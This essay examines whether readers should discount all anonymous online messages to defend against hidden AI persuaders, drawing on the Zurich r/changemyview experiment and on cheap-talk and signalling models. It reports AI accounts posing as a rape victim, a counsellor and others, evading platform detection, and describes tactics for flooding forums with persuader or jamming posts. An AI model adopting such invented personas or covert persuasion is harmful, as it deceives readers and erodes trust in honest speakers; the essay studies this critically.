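# Distrusting anonymous online messages as a defense against hidden AI persuaders

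## What the defense proposes and the ideas it rests on

A hidden AI persuader is an AI system that tries to change people's views while passing as an ordinary human account. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write forum comments that readers struggle to tell from a person's, and whoever runs them need not disclose that a machine wrote the comments. Platforms look for such accounts and remove those they find. Another proposal is for readers to give little or no weight to any message whose source they cannot check. Its supporters draw on models of strategic communication, the part of game theory about what people can learn from a speaker who may want to mislead them. Its critics answer that the policy keeps honest strangers from being heard and helps liars.

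### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a user-run discussion forum on Reddit, members post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. A poster who reconsiders, even in part, awards the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

The team described its method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model chose one by knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The team randomly assigned posts to three groups. In the "generic" group, the models received only the post. In the "personalization" group, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another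 model had guessed from the poster's last hundred posts and comments. In the third group, a model trained on past delta-winning comments imitated the forum's style. A researcher read the comments to screen out harmful ones.

Many of the accounts claimed personal histories. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found a first-person claim to some identity in 43% of them and an appeal to personal experience in 65%. A language model labeled the comments, but the two researchers checked a hundred of the identity cases themselves and found no systematic errors.

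The team reported that 18% of comments in the personalization group won a delta, compared with 17% in the generic group, 9% in the style-matched group, and 3% for ordinary human commenters. Guessing who the poster was therefore made almost no measurable difference in the study. The team also wrote that forum members never raised the concern that AI had produced the comments.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025, after it had finished. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told members on 26 April. They reported that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its approved plan to personalized ones without going back to the ethics commission, and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication. Days later its spokesperson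 told the technology site 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). By late May the researchers had also apologized, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

The figures come from an anonymous draft that no journal has refereed, and the study's design also has problems. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because it dropped every post that its author later deleted. If unpersuaded posters deleted more often than persuaded ones, the reported success rate is too high. The team randomly assigned an AI method to each post but did not randomize whether a human or an AI replied, so the 3% baseline comes from people who chose which posts to answer and when. The team adjusted for speed of reply and reports that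 the result held. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers had no control for bots among the posters, so some of the team's accounts may have been persuading other machines. A delta also records only what someone conceded in public, on a forum people visit to have their views challenged, and nobody checked a month later whether the new opinion had lasted.

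The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a cruder and lower rate of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 in every 100. That comment total does not match the released archive and probably includes comments that the draft excluded. The rate therefore cannot replace the team's figures, but it does suggest how much those figures depend on what one counts.

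Better-controlled research supports the general claim that AI persuades well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people held a written conversation with either a human persuader or an AI, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive. How much this matters outside a study is less clear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot but did not know its aim. On r/changemyview, everyone who replies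 openly wants to change the poster's mind, but the Zurich accounts concealed that nobody had lived the lives they described. Because the two cases involved different kinds of concealment, neither result can be used to predict the other.

### What blanket skepticism asks of a reader

An unverified message is one whose author, motive and content the reader has not checked and cannot easily check. Discounting a message means treating it as weaker evidence than the same message from a source known to be honest. Blanket skepticism means applying the same heavy discount to every unverified message from an unknown source, whatever it says. In its strictest form, such messages do not change the reader's opinion at all.

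One of the Zurich accounts posted a story about being abused at fifteen by a woman of twenty-two. A reader who follows the policy gives that story very little weight, and she gives just as little to a similar story from another account, whose owner may really have lived it. The policy deliberately treats both stories the same way because the reader can't tell them apart, and critics object to this equal treatment.

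Some people say they would adopt the policy. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) wrote that if AI accounts became prevalent, "I at least would become unpersuadable." Another saw no reason to care who wrote a comment, since any effect comes from the words. The second commenter is right about arguments that start from premises the reader already accepts, because she can test each step herself and the author's identity hardly matters. But testimony is only good evidence if someone was actually there, and most of the Zurich comments relied on experience. Even a sound argument can mislead when its author has picked only the facts that favor one side.

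Blanket skepticism differs from bot detection, which sorts accounts into human and automated and acts only on the automated ones. Reddit uses detection with some success. Alpert and Adams report that it removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, while the team says the forum's members had noticed nothing. The other 13 stayed up until the affair became public. Blanket skepticism is meant for accounts like these, which detection misses, because it doesn't require anyone to spot a machine. Its drawback is that it treats every human stranger with the distrust that detection reserves for suspected bots.

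Blanket skepticism differs from rejecting a claim one knows to be false. A reader who knows a claim is false has evidence about its content, so the source scarcely matters. Blanket skepticism applies before she has such evidence, and to true and false messages alike. It also does not tell her to believe the opposite of what a message says. If a stranger posts that a bridge is closed, the skeptic keeps whatever belief she already had about the bridge. If she concluded that it must be open, she would still be letting the stranger steer her.

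The policy also allows reading. A skeptic can take an idea from a stranger's comment and check it. Jaidka and Ahmed found that three-quarters of the AI comments referred to an outside source, such as a law or a research report. A reader who looks up the source and finds that it supports the claim can believe the claim because of the source, without trusting the account that pointed her to it. Someone who never opens the thread misses these leads, but she also avoids being swayed by a moving story. The skeptic has to trust herself to read the story and then disregard it, and whether people can do that has to be tested by experiment.

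### Four ideas from the theory of communication

The case for such a severe policy rests on a few ideas that economists and game theorists use to analyze any exchange in which one side knows more than the other.

A sender type is the kind of sender someone is, as distinct from what they say. A man at the door in a gas company jacket may be a gas fitter or a burglar, and the householder has to guess which from his jacket and his words. Online, the two types that matter here are the honest speaker and the hidden persuader. Knowing the sender's type doesn't settle whether a message is true, because an honest speaker can be mistaken and a persuader will use a true fact that suits their purpose.

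Cheap talk means messages that take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified, such as a market trader's claim that his melons are the sweetest in town. Cheap talk can still inform when the sender has no reason to mislead. A friend who texts that she is waiting at the north entrance gains nothing by lying, so the reader goes there. Cheap talk becomes less reliable when the sender's interests differ from the reader's, and a reader who knows nothing about the sender cannot tell whether they do.

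Theorists call it pooling when different types of sender send the same message, so that the message does not reveal the sender's type. For example, diligent and lazy job applicants both call themselves hard-working in cover letters, so the employer learns nothing from the phrase. A pooled message can still be useful. If nearly all applicants were diligent, an employer could hire based on the letter and seldom regret it. The formal models are meant to calculate how useful a pooled message is, which depends on the mix of senders.

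A costly signal is an act that is harder or more expensive for a dishonest sender than for an honest one, so people can use it to tell the two apart. A used-car dealer who offers a two-year warranty expects to pay little if the car is sound and a lot if it isn't, so the offer is evidence that the car is sound. A glossy brochure is also expensive, but it isn't evidence of the car's condition because it costs a dishonest dealer no more than an honest one.

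The defense applies these ideas to forums, where most comments are cheap talk. Personal details used to work as a weak costly signal, because remembering a life takes less effort than inventing one and keeping it consistent. Inventing a life takes a language model no more effort than writing anything else. The Zurich team could choose each post from sixteen drafts, and its accounts posed as survivors and counselors as needed. If a hidden persuader can write anything an honest stranger can, close reading will not tell them apart. Alpert and Adams hold that with a human speaker, "we can ask what they want" and then decide whether to trust the answer. This offers less protection on an anonymous forum, where the answer is another unverified message and human trolls lied about themselves long before language models did.

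### Anonymous and pseudonymous speakers

Whom this defense tells readers to distrust depends on what counts as an unknown source. Nobody can connect a fully anonymous message with anything its author wrote before, and the author loses nothing if it proves false. A lasting pseudonym hides the legal name but links the messages, so readers can look back over years of them, and an owner caught lying loses a reputation that took time to build. Another commenter under the Retraction Watch report described a small Reddit group devoted to an old video game and had no doubt that its members were human, "many of whom I know quite well". Those members may never have given their real names, but they are not unknown to one another in the sense that blanket skepticism requires.

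The Zurich accounts fell between these cases. They had usernames and visible histories, with an average of about 46 archived comments each. Together they collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. A reader who clicked on a profile would have found several months of well-received debate. But karma reflects whether other members liked a comment, and nobody had checked whether the events described in the comments had happened. A few months of approval is therefore much weaker evidence than a long record of claims that others could test.

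### Three positions and four questions

Supporters of blanket skepticism argue that readers protect themselves best by heavily discounting all anonymous messages, because a hidden persuader can copy any message an honest stranger might send. Opponents argue that this penalizes honest people who cannot prove they are honest, and that it helps guilty people dismiss true reports, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Those in the middle favor selective trust, judging each message by its author's record, the effort or money needed to send it, and whether anyone can check its claims.

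This dispute is partly about values, such as how many honest witnesses it is acceptable to ignore for each persuader kept out, but it depends mostly on four questions of fact. The first is whether readers suspect hidden persuaders at all, and whether they suspect the right accounts. If the draft is right, readers on r/changemyview suspected none of them. The second is whether suspicion protects people, since distrusting a story doesn't help a reader who is moved by it anyway. The third is whether general suspicion lowers belief in true speech as well as false, which opponents need evidence to show. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, raised a version of this worry when the Zurich experiment came out, asking whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members stopped trusting that they were talking to people. The fourth is whether liars benefit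 when distrust spreads, or whether the public sees through the excuse.

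## The case for discounting every unverified message

Writers who worry about hidden persuaders seldom explicitly recommend blanket skepticism. The security technologist Bruce Schneier comes closest in *On Moltbook*, a post about a social network for AI agents. He quotes a passage he calls "mostly right", about the point at which AI content becomes so easy to make and so hard to detect that an average person's "only rational response to anything online is bewildered disbelief". Sharadin (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, starts from the same difficulty, that neither software nor human readers can reliably spot machine-written text. He proposes a milder response, closer to selective trust, in which the public is taught what current models can do and which content to trust.

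Neither passage specifies how large the discount should be. The best material on that question is the economics of strategic communication. Economists developed these models mostly with experts, doctors and officials in mind, so applying them to anonymous posts requires extra assumptions.

### A sender with a known bias

In the simplest case, the reader knows the sender's interest. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such a sender can communicate when lying carries no direct penalty.

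Suppose a town council asks an engineer how much of a $1 million fund to spend on a bridge. The right sum is equally likely to be any amount from zero to the full million, and only the engineer knows it. The council wants to spend exactly that sum, but the engineer wants it to spend somewhat more. The extra amount, as a fraction of the fund, is his bias, b. Both sides know b, and he can name any figure he likes.

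Suppose the bias is $100,000, so b is 0.1. If the council took his figures literally, he would add $100,000 to each of them. The council would expect this and subtract $100,000, so he would add $200,000, and so on, which makes exact figures useless.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the engineer says "small job" if the bridge needs less than $300,000 and "large job" if it needs more. The council spends the middle of each range, which is $150,000 for a small job and $650,000 for a large one. If the bridge needs exactly $300,000, the engineer wants the council to spend $400,000, which is halfway between those two budgets, so he doesn't care which word he uses. If the bridge needs less, he prefers the smaller budget, and if it needs more, the larger one. He has no reason to lie, so the council can believe him, although it learns only the range.

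Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, work out where the dividing line falls for other biases. Call the line t, again as a fraction of the fund. The council spends t/2 on "small" and (1 + t)/2 on "large". An engineer whose bridge needs exactly t wants t + b, and he is indifferent if that lies midway between the two budgets:

t + b = 1/4 + t/2, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

As the bias b grows, the line moves down and "small" covers fewer cases. The line reaches zero when b is 1/4. The engineer then calls every job large, and the council spends the $500,000 it would have spent without asking him.

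A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. The equation for the dividing lines in *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) implies that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Only a limited number of such ranges can fit inside the fund. A bias of 1% of the fund allows at most seven distinct messages, 5% allows three, 10% allows two, and 25% allows only one, which is the same as silence.

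The figure of one quarter is specific to this example and would change with a different spread of possible costs. In general, senders with any such bias give ranges instead of exact figures, and under some further assumptions the reader does better as the two sides' preferences get closer. An engineer with a bias of 1/4 agrees with the council that bridges that need more money should get more, but he still can't tell it anything useful.

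A hidden persuader usually wants the same response whatever the facts are. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that a sender who cares only about getting that response cannot persuade a rational reader. Suppose some message did make the reader more favorable. The sender would then send it whether or not it was true. A reader who knew this would learn nothing from the message and would keep her original opinion.

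Little lists five changes to the situation that make persuasion possible again:

- The message costs less to send for people who have the facts on their side.
- The sender and the reader share some interests.
- The reader can verify the message.
- The sender has a reputation to protect.
- The sender can bind himself in advance to a rule about what he will say.

An unverified message from an unknown account usually gives the reader at most one reason to trust it, which is that the sender may share her interests. Many strangers do share her interest in the truth, but she can't tell which ones.

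### A sender with unknown motives

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know. Only conduct can show that a sender is reliable. He becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and he sometimes benefits from exploiting that credibility later. A new account has no track record, so the reader can only judge its message by how common persuaders are where she found it.

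In a simple model, a forum user posts that fumes from a battery plant are making the neighbors ill. Before reading the post, the reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Honest posters always say either that the neighbors are ill or that they are well, and they are right 90% of the time, whether or not the fumes are making people ill. Hidden persuaders, who work for a rival company, always say that the neighbors are ill. The persuader share, λ, is the fraction of the messages the reader sees on this question that come from persuaders.

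If the claim is true, a randomly chosen message supports it with probability 0.9(1 − λ) + λ, because nine-tenths of the honest posters and all of the persuaders support it. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.1(1 − λ) + λ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the message is if its claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = [0.9(1 − λ) + λ] / [0.1(1 − λ) + λ]

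The reader began at even odds, so the ratio is also her odds after reading one post.

| Persuader share (λ) | Likelihood ratio of a supporting post | Reader's confidence afterwards | Share of supporting posts that persuaders wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 83% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 77% | 33% |
| 1/3 | 2.3 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 52% | 95% |

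Even a few persuaders make messages much weaker evidence. When one message in ten comes from them, the ratio of support for a true claim to support for a false one falls from 9 to 4.8. Honest people rarely support a false claim, so the persuaders nearly double its support, from 10% of messages to 19%. Support for a true claim was already common, so it rises only from 90% to 91%.

Suppose the reader will sign a petition to close the plant only if she is at least 70% sure that the claim is true. She needs a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and a single post provides it only if λ is at most 1/3. If λ is higher, the post still shifts her opinion a little but doesn't change what she does. For this decision, she then behaves exactly like a blanket skeptic, even though she has weighed the evidence correctly. Supporters of the policy can fairly say that many decisions are yes-or-no choices like this one,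 such as whether to sign a petition or give money.

The cutoff depends on how sure she needs to be. A reader who wants to be 80% sure stops responding once λ passes 1/7, while one who needs only 60% keeps responding until λ reaches 3/5. The cutoff also depends on how accurate honest posters are. If they were right only 70% of the time, a post on a forum with no persuaders would leave her exactly 70% sure, and adding any persuaders would push her below her threshold.

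The persuader share λ is a share of messages rather than accounts, and software can post all day, so a small fraction of accounts can bring λ to 1/3. If 5% of accounts belong to persuaders and each posts 20 times as often as an honest account, persuaders send 100 messages for every 95 from honest users, or about 51% of the total. At the same posting rate, they would reach the 1/3 cutoff with only about 2.4% of accounts.

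The question *Supposing that the “Dead Internet Theory” is true or largely true*, posted on the forum LessWrong, concerns a more extreme case, in which bots make up more than half of the apparent people in some online debates. Even if only half of the participants were bots, but they posted 20 times as often as the humans, λ would be about 95% and the likelihood ratio about 1.04, so a post would be almost worthless as evidence.

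These posting rates are illustrative, and platforms can limit how often an account posts. But an operator who pays almost nothing per message has a reason to keep posting as long as readers respond. A low λ today is therefore weak evidence that λ will stay low once someone has enough to gain from persuading people on the forum.

### Ten strangers who agree

A reader who heavily discounts each message could still learn a great deal from a busy thread, if each account is an independent draw from the mix of honest posters and persuaders. With λ = 0.5, one supporting post has a ratio of 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. The ratios of independent posts multiply, so ten supporting posts have a combined ratio of about 236, which would leave the reader more than 99% sure of the claim.

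The multiplication only works if the ten accounts are independent of one another. Suppose there is an even chance that a single operator wrote all ten posts, and that otherwise they come from the same independent mix as before. The operator would have written them whether or not the claim was true. The ratio becomes

[0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰] / [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55¹⁰] ≈ 1.6.

Ten agreeing posts are now slightly weaker evidence than one post was before. If the only alternative to the operator is ten honest people, the ratio is even lower, at about 1.35. It is lower even though honest people should make better witnesses, because ten people who are each right 90% of the time all support a true claim only about 35% of the time. Perfect agreement therefore makes the operator more likely.

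Adding posts doesn't help much either. Let q be the chance that one operator wrote every post. If the claim is false, the reader still sees unanimous support with probability at least q, because a single operator would make every post agree. That probability is at most 1 if the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/q, however many posts there are. With an even chance of a single operator, the ratio can't exceed 2, even with a thousand posts. With a one in ten chance, the limit is 10, and ten posts from the λ = 0.5 mix give a ratio of only about 6.2.

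The Zurich team had 34 accounts and could easily have made ten seeming strangers agree. This is the strongest part of the case for heavy discounting, because people ordinarily treat agreement among strangers as a reason to believe them. The argument is weaker when a reader has good grounds to think the accounts belong to different people. If she could bring q down to 1%, the limit would rise to 100.

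### A sender who never stops posting

*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that a single liar may never give himself away, however long he talks.

In their model, a sender receives a long series of clues about whether a claim is true and posts a message after each one. Readers know that each clue is right 75% of the time. An honest sender reports what each clue shows, so in the long run about 75% of her messages support the claim if it is true, and about 25% if it is false. A persuader who wants readers to believe the claim either way can ignore the clues and post supporting messages at random 75% of the time. His record then looks exactly like that of an honest sender reporting a true claim.

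If a clumsier persuader made 90% of his messages support the claim, readers would eventually notice that no honest sender produces such a record and stop listening to him. Cheng and Hsiaw call misinformation "doublespeak" when its long-run pattern matches what a different type of sender would produce if the facts were different. They prove that readers are certain to learn the truth in the long run only if no type of sender uses doublespeak and no type sends pure noise.

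Their formula for the reader's final belief gives the same limit as the ten-post example. If the reader starts at even odds on the claim and thinks there is a probability q that the sender is a persuader, her belief in the claim approaches 1/(1 + q) as he sends more and more messages, 75% of which support it. When q is 1/2, the limit is 2/3. A reader who acts only when she is 70% sure would act on this sender's word only if q were below about 43%, no matter how many messages he sent.

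Cheng and Hsiaw also consider a malevolent sender, who reverses each clue before posting it so that readers will believe the opposite of the truth. A record with 75% support could then come from an honest sender and a true claim, or from a malevolent sender and a false one. A reader who starts at even odds on whether the claim is true and whether the sender is honest will still be at even odds on both after reading it. Readers who trust the sender to different degrees can move in opposite directions after seeing the same messages, because some take them at face value and others reverse them.

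One of the paper's examples of the persuader who ignores the clues is a doctor who takes money from a drug company. He recommends the company's drug in the same terms as a colleague who sincerely believes in it, so hearing the recommendation repeatedly doesn't help a patient tell which kind of doctor she has. Letting readers pay for a fact-check doesn't remove doublespeak from the model, because too few readers buy one to change what senders do. Senders' concern for their reputation can reduce doublespeak, but under some conditions that concern leaves only babbling.

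The result depends on the reader having no better source. Someone who can look up reliable inspection records for the battery plant doesn't have to guess what kind of person is posting about it. A second sender with unknown motives may not be enough, since he could be using doublespeak too.

### Why a flat rule

A reader can't observe λ, which makes it hard for her to do the calculation that the λ model seems to call for in place of a policy. She would have to estimate λ, work out the likelihood ratio and adjust her belief accordingly. The members of r/changemyview, who suspected nothing according to the Zurich team, behaved as though λ were zero.

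Suppose a reader thinks λ is 0.1 when it is really 0.5. One post leaves her 83% sure of a claim that is true only 63% of the time. Because 83% is above her 70% threshold, she signs the petition. That threshold would suit someone who loses 7 points by signing when the claim is false and gains 3 when it is true. With those stakes, she loses two-thirds of a point on average each time she acts on such a post, so she would do better to ignore the forum.

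In an earlier draft of their paper, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) similarly report that readers who face doublespeak can end up worse off than if they had ignored every message, provided the sender is likely enough to be a bad one. The losses fall on readers whose starting estimates are wrong, such as those who trust the sender more than he deserves. A rational reader with accurate estimates wouldn't be hurt, since she could always disregard the messages.

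In the 2023 version, Cheng and Hsiaw imagine a policymaker who wants readers to choose well but doesn't know what kind of sender they face. She can let the sender post without limit, post once, or not post at all. Unlimited posting is best if she is confident enough that the sender is good. If she thinks he may well be bad and that readers trust him too much, she can do better by allowing one message or none. A reader who discounts every unverified message imposes a similar restriction on herself, because she doubts her ability to judge how far to trust a stranger.

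A reader who discounts messages too heavily keeps the opinion she already had, while a reader who underestimates λ lets whoever posts most often change her opinion. This asymmetry is a better argument for a fixed rule than the λ formula is. It assumes that missing a true report usually does less harm than acting on a false one, which opponents of the policy dispute. The rule also doesn't protect readers who stay credulous.

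### What the models do not support

Even so, the λ model as defined justifies only a graded discount, not blanket skepticism. The likelihood ratio stays above 1 for every λ below 1, so a stranger's claim remains some evidence as long as any honest people are posting. At λ = 0.5, one post should move the reader from 50% to 63%. She can reasonably refuse to sign a petition at that level of confidence, but she might spend ten minutes looking up the plant's inspection record, because she loses little time if the claim turns out to be false.

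The model also treats claims and denials very differently. In the example, only honest people post that the neighbors are well, with probability 0.1 if the fumes are making people ill and 0.9 if they aren't. The number of persuaders changes both probabilities by the same proportion, so a denial is nine times more probable if the claim is false, whatever the value of λ. Even if nine in ten messages came from the rival company's accounts, one post saying that the neighbors were well should lower the reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 10%.

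A policy that discounts every message equally, whatever it says, also discards evidence when the persuader is one-sided, as in Cheng and Hsiaw. If only 25% of a sender's messages support the claim, every reader concludes that the sender is honest and the claim is false, because a one-sided persuader would never have produced that record.

To use it, however, the reader has to know which side the persuaders are on. The owner of the battery plant may be running accounts too. If half of the persuaders always say the neighbors are ill and the other half always say they are well, then at λ = 0.5 a post that says they are ill has a likelihood ratio of (0.45 + 0.25)/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 2.3. A post that says they are well has the same strength in the opposite direction, down from 9. If the reader doesn't know which side the persuaders are on, she should discount both sides equally, as blanket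 skepticism requires.

The equal discount needn't be as heavy, though. With rival persuaders on both sides, a reader who wants to be 70% sure can keep responding to single posts until λ reaches 1/2, rather than 1/3. A persuader who plans ahead may also post against his own interest to gain trust he can use later, as Sobel's 1985 paper suggests. A reader who gives such posts full weight assumes that the persuader isn't that patient.

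Another weakness of the λ model is that honest posters behave the same way however many persuaders there are. Srivastava and colleagues let speakers adjust, returning to the case of the biased engineer and adding a second type of sender, who knows nothing about the bridge and always wants more spending. Suppose the engineer's bias is 0.1 and the council thinks there is an even chance that it is hearing from the ignorant type. "Large job" is now weaker evidence, so the council responds to it with about $550,000 instead of $650,000. An engineer with a modest job then has more reason to say "large," and by the model's equations the cutoff between "small" and "large" falls from $300,000 to about $234,000. The council and the engineer both end up worse off. A persuader can therefore make informed people's messages less informative, as well as diluting them.

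An ignorant sender can also help the council. If he always wants less spending, he counteracts the engineer's bias. With a bias of 0.2 and a one in ten chance that the sender is ignorant, the line rises from $100,000 to about $227,000. The word "small" becomes more useful, and the council does better than if it were sure of hearing from the engineer. This requires a particular combination of motives, which nobody should count on finding in a forum thread. But it shows that the presence of someone who doesn't care about the truth doesn't always make readers worse off.

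The most serious difficulty for the defense is that distrust can sustain itself. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains why every cheap-talk game that has any equilibrium has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and readers ignore them. A sender whose messages are ignored gains nothing by making them fit the facts, so he may as well say anything, and readers are then right to ignore him. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

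A reader can disbelieve a sender, and the sender can write carelessly as a result, even when both want exactly the same thing. As Wolitzky notes, the same two people could also settle into a different equilibrium, in which the sender reveals everything he knows and the reader believes him. Only their expectations of each other differ between the two cases. So if nobody on a forum believes strangers, and strangers post carelessly as a result, that doesn't prove the forum was ever full of persuaders.

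How much this matters in practice depends on whether honest people keep telling the truth when readers discount their messages. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007), a set of lecture slides, describes two variants of the Crawford and Sobel model in which babbling is no longer an equilibrium. In Chen's variant, some senders always tell the truth and some readers always take messages at face value. In Kartik's, lying itself makes senders worse off. Most forums probably have members who dislike lying and members who believe what they read, so complete babbling seems unlikely.

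A partial collapse is easier to imagine. Suppose λ is 0.2, so that one post leaves the reader 77% sure and she still acts on it. If half of the honest posters stop posting because too many other readers ignore them, λ rises to 1/3 with no new persuaders, and any further increase would stop her from responding. If she then stops listening, her caution is correct for the forum as it now is, but other readers' earlier distrust helped make it that way.

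## The case against: honest anonymous speakers lose their audience

Critics of blanket skepticism can accept the λ model. They object that defenders of skepticism count the mistakes a skeptic avoids but not what she would have learned from honest strangers. Adding payoffs to the model makes it possible to measure both.

### What the skeptic gives up

In the earlier example of the petition against the battery plant, the reader gains 3 points by signing if the claim is true, loses 7 if it is false, and gets 0 if she doesn't sign. Without further information, she considers the claim equally likely to be true or false. Signing would then lose her 2 points on average, so she doesn't sign.

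Suppose she signs whenever a post says the neighbors are ill. Since honest posters are right 90% of the time, an honest message is worth

0.5 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 7 = 1 point.

Following a persuader is the same as signing blindly, which loses her 2 points. The average message is therefore worth (1 − λ) − 2λ, or 1 − 3λ.

| Persuader share (λ) | Reader who trusts every post | Reader who ignores every post | Reader who could identify the persuaders |
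|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

These averages include the posts that say the neighbors are well, which leave her at 0 because she doesn't sign.

When λ is below 1/3, the skeptic scores lower than a reader who believes everybody. Above 1/3 she scores higher, but only because her score stays at zero while the other reader's is negative. At λ = 0.5, a reader who could pick out the honest posts would still gain half a point per message, which the skeptic misses by ignoring the forum.

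The case for a flat rule relied on readers being unable to observe λ, but in this example that uncertainty alone doesn't justify ignoring the forum. The value of a message falls linearly as λ rises, so a reader needs only her average estimate of λ to decide whether to trust the forum. If she thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, her average is 0.3, and she gains a tenth of a point per message by trusting it.

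A defender can reply that the reader's average still has to be roughly right. The stakes also matter. If she lost 20 points instead of 7 by signing a mistaken petition, trusting posts would no longer benefit her once λ passed about 4%. For decisions like that, a reader loses very little by ignoring strangers.

The table counts only the reader's own points, but signing also affects other people. The neighbors stay ill if the fumes are real and nobody signs, and the plant's workers lose their jobs if the fumes aren't real and everybody signs. Neither policy is always better for outsiders.

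### When the aim is to make people stop listening

So far the persuader has wanted readers to believe him, but the owner of the battery plant might be satisfied if they believed nobody. He only needs residents' reports of illness on the forum to have no effect.

Suppose the reader sees 100 honest messages, each about a separate decision like the petition, and together they are worth 100 points to her. If the owner adds 50 messages that support every such claim, true or false, λ reaches 1/3 and the whole collection is worth nothing to her, so she might as well stop reading. The owner can therefore get people to ignore these claims by posting in support of them.

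Unlike an ordinary persuader, a jammer gains when readers find out about his accounts, because readers who don't know about them will go on signing petitions. He might even expose some of the accounts himself. If readers already practice blanket skepticism, he needs no accounts, because they ignore the residents' reports even when λ is zero.

The defender can fairly answthat continuing to trust a jammer doesn't defeat him, and that the reader loses half a point per message by doing so at λ = 0.5. The flood has destroyed the forum's value to her, and skepticism only limits the damage. The defender could also argue that skepticism deters persuaders. An operator who posts to change minds has no reason to continue if nobody responds, so λ might fall if enough readers stopped listening.

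That argument works against an operator who wants to be believed, but not against one who wants to keep others from being heard, because widespread skepticism does that for him. It also requires many readers to act together. A single skeptic among thousands of trusting readers won't deter an operator, and she still misses what honest posters could have told her.

It is hard to say how often anyone jams a forum on purpose. Moore (2018), in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, mentions automated or paid commenters in connection with the Chinese and Russian governments and Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. He treats the practice as an attempt to deceive listeners. But an operator who wants people to give up on the discussion may post much the same comments as one who wants them to believe a claim, so the comments alone don't reveal the aim.

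### Honest people who hide what they know

Suspicion can also change what honest people are willing to say. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken only so that he will listen to her later.

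In Morris's model, an adviser receives a private clue about the right answer to a yes-or-no question. An honest adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants him to lean toward yes. The decision maker doesn't know which kind of adviser he has, but after he acts, he learns the right answer and revises his opinion of the adviser.

Suppose clues are right 75% of the time and the decision maker starts with an even chance that the adviser is honest. Suppose also that honest advisers report their clues and biased ones always say yes. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

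- If the adviser says yes and is right, his confidence in her honesty falls from 50% to 43%.
- If she says yes and is wrong, it falls to 20%.
- If she says no, it rises to 100%, even if she is wrong, because only honest advisers ever say no.

The honest adviser loses credibility when she tells an unwelcome truth, and she doesn't regain it when events prove her right. Her next piece of advice therefore has less effect on the listener. A yes from an adviser he fully trusts would raise his belief from 50% to 75%, but after she has said yes once and been right, her next yes will raise it only to 57%.

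Whether an honest adviser tells the truth depends on how much her later advice matters. If the biased adviser cares equally about the two decisions, Morris's equations imply that an honest one will stop reporting every clue truthfully once the later decision matters about twelve times as much to her as the present one. If the later decision matters enough, neither kind of adviser communicates anything. Honest advisers say "no" more often to protect their reputations, which makes a "yes" look worse. The decision maker would no longer believe a "yes", so biased advisers have less reason to say it and start to copy the honest ones. Once both kinds say the same things, he learns nothing from either, and the honest adviser's caution hasn't protected her reputation.

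The nearest equivalent on a forum is a person who fears that readers will mistake her for a bot. Her "yes" is anything they associate with hidden persuaders, such as an opinion that operators are known to push, a personal story like those the Zurich accounts invented, or just fluent prose. Readers lose little if she roughens her style, and Morris regards such changes as innocuous when listeners can still recover the meaning. But if a survivor of abuse leaves out what happened to her because it resembles a fabricated story, readers lose that evidence. A language model can then imitate her reticence as easily as it imitated the stories.

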